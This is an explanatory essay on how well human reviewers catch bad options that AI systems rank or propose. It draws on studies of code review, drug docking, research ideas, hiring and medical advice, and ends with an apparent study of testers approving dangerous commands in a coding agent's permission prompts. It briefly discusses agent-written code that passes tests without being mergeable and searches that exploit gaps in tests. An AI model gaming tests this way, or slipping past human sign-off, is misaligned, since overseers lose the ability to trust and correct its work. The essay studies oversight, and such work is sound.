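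Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study directly, and FrontierCode is also the closest thing to a follow-up. It is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change, and software applies their criteria. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Stronger models have come out since, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0. The scores suggest that models newer than those METR tested still write working code that maintainers wouldn't merge, but they don't show how often a maintainer with an ordinary workload would notice the problems.

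METR's agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt at each problem, with no chance to revise after feedback, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

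The most important limit of METR's data as evidence about shortlists is that the models didn't search widely. Each model submitted one change per problem, and the tests passed or failed changes rather than ranking them. An agent that wrote 10,000 versions and kept whichever passed would find more changes that exploit gaps in the tests. We can't tell from METR's data whether maintainers would catch those changes more or less often.

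In ordinary work, maintainers may let more through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does, and found that projects had merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes added warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. Some added findings from a security checker, with no visible discussion of them. A warning isn't always a real fault, but anyone could have looked these warnings up.

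A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a fault. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones when both had passed the automated checks. For tidying-up changes, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. The researchers found no sign that experience altered the pattern. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers left no comment when closing most of the changes they had marked as AI slop, and that they closed some just for looking AI-generated. Rejecting work for its origin raises f along with d, and it doesn't separate good AI-written changes from bad ones. METR avoided most of this problem by hiding the author from reviewers.

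### Chemists inspecting docked molecules

Nobody checked how the changes in METR's study would have worked out in use. In drug searches, by contrast, a laboratory tests the picks. In 2019 Shoichet's laboratory and its collaborators published a search in which they compared chemists' picks with automatic picks from the same part of the ranking. The search is old and much smaller than later ones, but few others allow such a direct comparison.

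The team docked 138 million molecules against the dopamine D4 receptor and grouped the high scorers by structure. Chemists picked 124 molecules by eye from the top 1,000 groups, looking for good and varied contacts with the receptor and passing over molecules that would have to bend into a strained shape to fit. The team took another 114 molecules from the same ranks by score alone. The laboratory tested all of them the same way. A molecule counted as a hit if 10 micromolar of it displaced more than half of a radioactive marker from the receptor.

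The hit rate was about 24% for both the hand-picked and the automatic group, so roughly three quarters of the molecules the chemists chose by eye didn't work. But the chemists' hits tended to be stronger. Of the hits in the hand-picked group, 44% bound well at concentrations below 1 micromolar, compared with 27% in the automatic group. The strongest molecule in the study, active at 180 picomolar, was also a chemist's pick.

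Whether the chemists worked as a filter depends on which molecules count as bad. If bad molecules are those that don't bind, inspection left the odds of bad to good unchanged and was a rubber stamp. If they are all molecules that aren't sub-micromolar hits, inspection cut the odds from about 14 to 1 to about 8.5 to 1. That makes the reviewer's fraction in the odds rule about 0.6, compared with 0.11 for the reviewer with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

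Even this modest effect is uncertain, because the percentages work out at roughly 13 strong hits out of 30 for the chemists and 7 out of 27 for the score, a gap that chance could easily produce. For a drug company, a few very strong molecules may still be worth more than a better hit rate, since chemists can build on the best one and drop the rest.

One likely reason inspection didn't help more is that the chemists were looking at the docking software's own model of how each molecule sits in the receptor. If the software had put a molecule in the wrong place, the chemist was giving it credit for contacts that don't exist. That part of the chemists' evidence therefore had the same errors as the score.

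The check for strain probably did add information that the score missed, and strained shapes turned out to be the main kind of artifact for this receptor. The check still didn't raise the hit rate. There may have been few artifacts to remove, because they are common among the top scores mainly in much larger searches. The chemists might have filtered better in a search of a billion molecules, but this experiment can't show that.

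### Experts rating research ideas before anyone tries them

The clearest case of reviewers approving things that later disappointed comes from AI research. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 researchers. All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased.

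The AI ideas came from a search much like the one behind a hiring shortlist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. To rank these, the researchers used acceptance at ICLR, a leading AI conference, as a proxy for a good idea. They showed several models pairs of submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one most often, 71.4% of the time. It then compared its own ideas in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas with the most wins ranked highest.

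The score was therefore a proxy for what conference reviewers like, and 72 of the 79 experts who rated the ideas had themselves reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They spent about half an hour on each idea and didn't know where it came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the top-ranked AI ideas 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10).

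Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 other researchers try the ideas out, randomly assigning each person an idea on a topic that person had chosen. The participants carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, spending 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 experts rated the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI.

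| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). The AI ideas also ended up below the human ones, but this could be chance. That gap is significant only if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, and several reviews of the same project aren't separate evidence about whether AI or human ideas are better. With one data point per idea, the p-value for the overall score is 0.175. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but we can't tell from this study whether they were worse.

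Chance may explain part of the 1.98-point fall. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 5.38 before the work began, while all 49 of the ranker's top ideas averaged 4.83. If those 24 had scored higher by luck, a drop of about half a point would be unsurprising, but most of the fall would remain unexplained.

The first reviewers' scores also did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few ideas, these estimates are very rough, and the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.3. But if it is near zero, a manager who approved only the higher-rated half of the AI ideas would have got about the same results as one who approved half at random.

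One possible explanation is that the reviewers were guessing. Si and colleagues split the first group of reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half placed among the best and worst. The halves agreed only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another possible explanation is that the reviewers responded to the qualities that made the AI ideas score well, and overrated those ideas as a result.

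Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect human ideas as much as AI ones. The reviewers' average forecast of the human ideas' effectiveness was about right, at 4.83 against 4.78 afterwards, but their forecast for AI ideas was nearly two points too high. This looks like the kind of shared error that the independence condition rules out.

The ranking is unlikely to be the only source of that error, though. The ranker that did quite well at predicting conference decisions agreed with the experts on these ideas only 53% of the time, so it can't have selected very effectively for what they liked. The ideas may have been appealing before any ranking, perhaps because a model trained on many papers is good at writing text that sounds like one.

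The reviewers of the finished projects noticed problems that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Above all, they could see whether the method worked, while the first reviewers had to rely on assumptions. Some of the first reviewers said so, including one who wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "This is pretty hard to predict".

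A few projects became less ambitious during execution. One AI idea impressed a reviewer because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages, but the person carrying it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Si and colleagues found six such substitutions, all in AI ideas. Even without those six, scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas.

Looking up related work may not help reviewers much in spotting options that only score well. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs. Access to other papers didn't prevent this, presumably because no earlier paper reports whether an untested change would work.

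The AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old, so the study is weak evidence of how good such ideas are today. The human ideas were not the researchers' best either. Most researchers came up with theirs for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The evidence about reviewers should stay relevant longer than the evidence about the model, because people still have to judge a proposal without its results. However, it comes from a single field, and "after" here means after a short paper, not after years of use.

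### Which flaws show before use

The maintainers found much to object to and the idea reviewers found little that mattered, mostly because the two groups had different material to review. Expertise doesn't explain the difference, since all of the reviewers were specialists.

| Reviewers | Evidence beyond the score | Flaws they could catch | Flaws they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainers | The code itself and their knowledge of the project | Wrong fixes, damage to other code, poor quality | Unknown, because nobody put the changes to use |
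| D4 chemists | Strain, and contacts as the docking software drew them | Perhaps some weak binding | Most failures to bind |
| Idea reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues | Their knowledge of the field | Few that predicted the results | Methods that don't work |

Faults in code are usually visible in the code itself, so a maintainer who reads far enough can find them. But a molecule that won't bind may look the same on a screen as one that will, and an idea that won't work can still make a good proposal. The reviewers of the finished research projects came from much the same population as the reviewers of the proposals and used a similar form, but they found more weaknesses because someone had already carried out the research.

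Some faults don't show on reading, but a simple check would reveal them. One AI idea proposed an experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist. The person who carried out the project discovered this, but a reviewer could have found out with a quick search.

A recruiter signing off on five names may face problems that range from obvious to undetectable. The recruiter can spot a placeholder in the education section by reading it, and can expose an invented degree by calling the university. But on the day of the decision, there may be no sign that an applicant will fall out with the whole team by spring. For applicants like that, d will be close to f however carefully the recruiter reads.

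The faults that are easiest to find will probably be the first to disappear as software improves. In METR's study, Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers hardly more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it failed the tests less often, and more of its failures were due to code quality alone. If an organisation also uses its reviewers' past approvals to guide the search, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those the reviewers can't see.

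## How a ranked recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

The experts who rated research ideas didn't know which ones came from AI, so no ranking could influence them. A recruiter signing off on a shortlist sees applicants in ranked order with a score beside each name. The ranking and scores can change the recruiter's decision even when the files contain everything needed to spot a bad applicant.

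A ranking can change a recruiter's decision in at least three ways. The recruiter may look mainly at the names near the top. The recruiter's own opinion of an applicant may shift towards the score, which psychologists call anchoring. Or the recruiter may form the same opinion as before but need less evidence to approve. Making recruiters read every file in full would deal with the first problem but might not fix the other two.

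### Where people look

In the classic experiment on attention, *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) tracked college students' eye movements during search tasks on Google. One group saw the results in Google's order. The researchers secretly swapped the first two results for a second group and reversed the list of ten for a third. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text under those links was less relevant. They examined the worse lists more closely, but still succeeded less often than students with the normal list.

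In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 German students in April 2016. The top result got about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when it was moved to second place, and about 50% when it was at the bottom of the list. Nobody with the normal list clicked first on any of the last five results. When the list was reversed, putting those five at the top, some of them got up to 10% of first clicks.

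Position still mattered, but half of the clicks went to the best result even when it was in the worst place. Position influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. This is more encouraging for human review than the original result. However, the group was small and mostly made up of library and information science students, who may have learned about search engines in class. They also rated each result's relevance after choosing, so they may have rated the links they had clicked too generously.

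*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found no link between an accurate result's rank and how much people trusted it, and people distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high. Rank may influence which results people read more than whether they believe them.

Extra attention to the top of the list isn't obviously bad for sign-off, since false high scorers appear there. The bigger risk is that people neglect whatever the software doesn't highlight. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked up passages of text, some of them with automated suggestions. Of the passages for which the software had no suggestion, the median expert working without suggestions marked 74%, and the median expert working with them marked 58%. A dashboard that highlights the skills matching a job advert might similarly lead a recruiter to skim the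 education section, though the study didn't test anything like that.

Attention also affects how much an employer can learn from its logs. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, concluded that clicks are informative but biased. Clicks are fairly good evidence of which of two results a person prefers, but weaker evidence that either result is good. The same is probably true of a recruiter's approvals.

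### How a score pulls an opinion towards it

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, separately measures anchoring and automation bias, which are easy to confuse. Participants estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Any shift towards the AI's estimate counts as anchoring. It counts as automation bias only if the participant's first estimate is on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, the AI's is on the wrong side, and the participant's second estimate is also on the wrong side.

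Suppose the true figure is 35% and the AI's estimate is 15%. Someone who moves from 40% to 30% after seeing the estimate has anchored on it without harm, since both answers are 5 points off, but someone who moves from 30% to 20% ends up 15 points off instead of 5.

Suppose a recruiter rates applicants out of 100, approves anyone above 60, and would give one applicant 50 on the file alone. If the recruiter moves that rating 30% of the way towards the software's score, a software score of 60 raises it to 53 and the applicant still fails. A software score of 90 raises it to 62 and the applicant gets through. This anchoring raises a rating most when the software's score is furthest above the recruiter's own opinion, so it gives the most help to applicants who only score well.

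A ranked recommendation also makes the reviewer's evidence less independent of the score. In the earlier bell-curve model, if the reviewer's errors start out uncorrelated with the score's, moving the reviewer 30% of the way towards the score raises the correlation to about 0.39. Moving halfway raises it to 0.71.

When the score's errors are random, a reviewer who adjusts their judgement toward it gets a better estimate, because averaging two opinions is more accurate than relying on either alone. The adjustment is a mistake when the score is badly wrong about a few top-ranked options and the reviewer's job is to find them.

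Some of the largest measured effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but they still rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong.

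A reader who agrees with a wrong suggestion hasn't necessarily deferred to it, because people and software can make the same mistake independently. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which readers diagnosed cases with and without AI. In 93 readings, the assisted diagnosis matched a wrong answer from the AI. The reader had also been wrong without AI in 81 of those, and had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in the other 12. Across all 5,264 assisted readings, 477 went from wrong to right.

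Counting all 93 as deference would overstate it nearly eightfold. The distinction also affects the remedy, because hiding the score from a recruiter would prevent deference but wouldn't help a recruiter who is impressed by the same polished CV that the software scored highly.

### Choosing three résumés out of five

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to a recruiter's job. It collected usable data from 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for the next stage. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half well paid and half poorly paid.

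Four of the five résumés were about equally good. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four most similar for each job. Two of the four candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. The fifth was written for a different occupation.

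The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control how often it favoured White candidates. To set the moderate bias, they measured how three real language models ranked such résumés and used the average, then also tested the same bias with the groups reversed. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Anyone who avoided the fifth résumé had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often participants then picked both of them.

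| AI advice | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

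Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose about evenly. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its recommendations so closely that the differences weren't statistically significant. When it was severely biased, they chose both recommended candidates in 85% to 91% of scenarios. The scenario without advice always came first, but order can't explain the results, because neutral advice appeared at random among the later scenarios and also produced a roughly even split.

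People with a low opinion of the AI's advice were still influenced by it. Among those who called the advice poor, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs cut the chance of favouring those candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among participants who said the advice wasn't important to them, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched a familiar stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias was more obvious. These comparisons were exploratory, so the results are tentative.

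The researchers also had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations before choosing. Those participants picked against the stereotype up to 13 points more often in some comparisons, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

The main limit of this experiment as evidence about shortlists is that the four candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the selection. For someone with four minutes to choose three of four decent résumés, the recommendation is a convenient tie-breaker. A person who uses it that way might still reject an applicant with a placeholder in the education section. The experiment shows strong deference and a serious problem of discrimination, but it does not show that advice stops people from rejecting a bad option.

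The fifth résumé, which belonged to an unqualified candidate, came close to testing that. Participants picked this candidate in 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%), whereas random picks would have included the candidate 60% of the time, so most people noticed the lack of qualifications. But the AI never recommended this candidate, and Wilson and colleagues removed the 345 scenarios as failed attention checks. (They removed another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.) We would learn much more about sign-off from an experiment in which the AI recommends the unqualified candidate.

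### How much evidence an approval needs

Even a reviewer who reads everything and keeps an independent opinion has to decide how good is good enough. That threshold is the criterion, and the ability to tell good options from bad is the sensitivity, as in the earlier study of AI models that check other systems' work. To calculate both from d and f, let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

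sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = [z(d) + z(f)] / 2

A reviewer who rubber-stamps every option has a sensitivity of zero. A criterion of zero means the reviewer is as likely to approve a bad option as to reject a good one. A reviewer with a negative criterion approves more readily than that, and one with a positive criterion approves less readily.

| Reviewer from the earlier examples | d | f | Sensitivity | Criterion |
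|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Experts checking ratings of teaching videos | 0.44 | 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.72 |
| Testers facing dangerous commands | 0.136 | 0.03 | 0.78 | −1.49 |

The testers in the last row aren't very good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and they also approve very readily. If they became as strict as the strong reviewer without getting better at telling the two apart, they would catch 65% of dangerous commands but block 35% of safe ones, and most users would probably switch off the prompts within a day.

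Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how an AI recommendation changes people's judgement. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without AI. Three groups got a verdict from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got tools for examining the evidence but no verdict. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

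Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw a bare verdict needed less evidence than people without AI to say that the theme was there, a shift of 0.19 on the criterion scale. The shift was 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. People who examined the evidence without a verdict kept roughly the same criterion as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with a bare verdict.

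If the strong reviewer's criterion fell by 0.34 with no change in sensitivity, d would drop from 0.90 to 0.83 and f from 0.10 to 0.05. By the odds rule, on a shortlist that is 10% bad, the bad share after review would rise from 1.2% to 2.0%. Review would be less effective, but it would still reject most of the bad options.

The shift could be larger in a real sign-off, because every option on a shortlist is already recommended, whereas the AI's advice in this experiment could be yes or no. A lower criterion isn't always a fault, though. Participants without AI were quite strict, and being slightly less strict apparently didn't reduce their accuracy. It's a problem for sign-off mainly because approving a bad option often does more harm than rejecting a good one.

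Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. Knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, which suggests that knowing more doesn't make people stricter. This result is weaker evidence that the AI shifted both groups by the same amount.

### When rejecting takes more work

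The criterion can also move because rejecting is a nuisance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had made up the AI's answers, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

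Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, so d and f both fell. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. This is roughly what would happen if only the criterion had moved. An employer may get the same effect if it asks recruiters to justify each rejection in writing but lets them approve with one click.

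The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Like the maintainers and the idea reviewers, participants could reject what they could see was wrong.

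Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures, so part of their advantage may just come from being readier to reject. That habit improves accuracy when four of the seven figures are wrong, but on a shortlist where nine in ten names are good, it could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

It made no real difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either, though it was only £0.75. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how much the suggestions swayed people. Some of the errors that participants missed may have been too hard for them to spot.

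### Physicians working with a failing AI

The heart-sound trial did measure how well people could do alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but they had set its answers by hand. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

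The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so a physician was right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. They therefore accepted 42% of the wrong answers they saw in that block.

Half of the physicians heard each recording and gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers showed no statistically significant decline across the four blocks, even when the sounds and pictures didn't match, but their final answers got worse. From the second block onwards, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it. A lack of evidence or a shared error doesn't easily explain this, because many of them already had the right answer and changed it.

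In the last block, people who had judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer before judging. With 24 people in each group, the gap in that block could be chance (p ≈ 0.09 by a rough calculation from the published averages), but the pattern over all four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). The trial therefore doesn't support judging first as a remedy, and it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

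The physicians seem to have doubted themselves at least as much as the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers during the trial, although those answers were as good as before. Trust in the AI also fell, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement first.

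About 38% of these "physicians" were final-year medical students, and 46% of all participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. A total failure of the AI also differs from the usual shortlist problem, where most of the options may be fine and one or two score well without being good. The first block, with a single error in ten, is closer to that problem, but Schlicker and colleagues report only overall accuracy for it, not how often the physicians caught the error.

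### Where reviewers resisted

People don't always follow the software, and some of the best evidence comes from working recruiters. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, its software has started each search by showing them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these jobs and found that the recruiters skipped the recommendations in 21,695 of them, or 37%. Kaya works at Jobindex.

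Kaya and Bogers compared how likely women and men in the database were to be picked. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be picked.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top candidates, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted from the software's list | 0.79 |
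| All candidates contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
| All candidates contacted when recruiters used the list and then searched themselves | 0.85 |

The first row covers all jobs. For jobs where recruiters used the list, the figure is 0.71, so their picks from it were still clearly more balanced than the software's top candidates. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, people reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly. The Jobindex recruiters were professionals, contacted about 23 people per job, and could search for others if they didn't like the list. They may also have valued things in a CV that the software underrated. It is harder to establish that they deliberately corrected the imbalance, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them.

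The recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the last two rows may partly reflect different kinds of job. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the candidates were, and Jobindex doesn't learn who was hired. The study shows that recruiters departed from the ranking in a consistent direction, but not that they removed people who only scored well.

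In several other studies, people resisted advice they should have taken. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found that cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases of this condition, a narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified every severe case, but its advice barely changed the cardiologists' diagnoses, and the most experienced changed theirs least. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

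A cardiologist who ignores good advice would presumably ignore bad advice too. A reviewer equally stubborn about a shortlist would have a high d and a high f, and might not improve the mix at all.

Selective resistance is more useful, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, showed signs of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets and members of the public made an identification, saw advice, and decided whether to switch. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and although the cadets were harder to mislead, they didn't seem to be similarly better at accepting correct advice.

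People were most selective in resisting the AI when the fault was obvious, as with the typing errors in the greenhouse gas figures. But the heart-sound trial suggests that having the right answer isn't enough if the reviewer is unsure of it. On average, those physicians rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling, and they often gave way when the AI disagreed. Confidence may be part of what set the experienced cardiologists apart, in both good and bad ways. A recruiter who sees a placeholder in the education section will have little doubt that something is wrong, whatever the score. They will be less sure about a career history that seems slightly too neat, and a score of 95 could easily persuade them to accept it.

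## How time and repetition lower detection

A recruiter who doubts a career history because it looks slightly too neat can phone a former employer, but the call may take ten minutes. The recruiter has time to follow up every doubt when signing off five names, but has to choose which ones to pursue when there are several hundred. After more than a hundred names, the recruiter may also stop having doubts.

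### Eight hours of reviewing

If an organisation pays for eight hours of review, split equally among the options, the reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each of 100 options, 29 seconds for each of 1,000, and just under 3 seconds for each of 10,010. In the earlier example with a pool of a billion, chemists would have to read 10,010 entries to find ten good molecules.

A simple model of search shows what this could do to the detection rate. Assume that every bad option has one telltale fault, and that a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to find it in each further second. Let D be the share of bad options that the reviewer would catch with unlimited time, and h the number of seconds it takes to catch half of those. With t seconds per option,

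d = D × (1 − 0.5^(t/h))

The table uses D = 0.9 and h = 30 seconds. It assumes that 10% of the options are bad and that the reviewer never rejects a good one.

| Options in eight hours | Time per option | d | Bad options caught | Bad share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 0.90 | 9 of 10 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 0.44 | 44 of 100 | 5.9% |
| 10,010 | 2.9 seconds | 0.06 | 58 of 1,001 | 9.5% |

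The 30-second figure is invented, but other values give the same pattern. Speeding up lowers detection only slightly when the reviewer has plenty of time. For example, the reviewer with 100 options could work twice as fast and still catch 87% of the bad ones. But halving the time roughly halves d when there are only a few seconds per option.

Measurements of this curve are patchy. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed about 600 programs whose programmers had logged how fast they reviewed their own code. Slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for the programmers' ability, and reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half. At 200 lines an hour, or 18 seconds a line, a reviewer covers 16 lines in 4.8 minutes and fewer than two in 29 seconds.

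In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made a major miss in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. These are misses per scan, not per abnormality, so they don't translate directly into d, but detection clearly fell at the higher speed.

Some faults are visible at a glance. In a 1975 experiment, radiologists who saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second recognised 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% with unlimited time. Time pressure affects the detection of each kind of fault differently, so as recruiters become more hurried, they will stop catching invented degrees long before they stop catching placeholders left in CVs.

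Hurried reviewers also take shortcuts, some of which rely on the score itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. To save effort, the developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the software also ranks its options by whether they pass those tests, a reviewer who relies on them adds no further check.

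Reviewers don't have to divide their time evenly, though. *Docking for EP4R antagonists active against inflammatory pain* (Gahbauer, DeLeon and colleagues, 2023) describes a search by Shoichet's laboratory and its collaborators for molecules that block a receptor involved in pain. They docked about 400 million molecules, grouped and filtered the 300,000 with the best scores, looked at 10,000 by eye, and bought 40. At 30 seconds per molecule, the visual review would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. But someone who needs only 40 can discard most of the list at a glance and save the time for the finalists. The team tested those 40 and another 31 from a similar second search, and six of the 71 blocked the receptor.

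This approach rejects nearly all of the good options along with the bad ones. Chemists can accept that because they have plenty of other molecules to choose from, but the approach doesn't help a reviewer who has to answer every request before work can continue.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Programmers who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in manual mode are in that position, because the agent asks for permission before it acts. The d = 0.136 in the earlier examples comes from Anthropic's study of these requests, published in August 2026.

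Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic also tested "auto mode" on the same commands. Auto mode is an automated check that was about to replace the prompts as the default.

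| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

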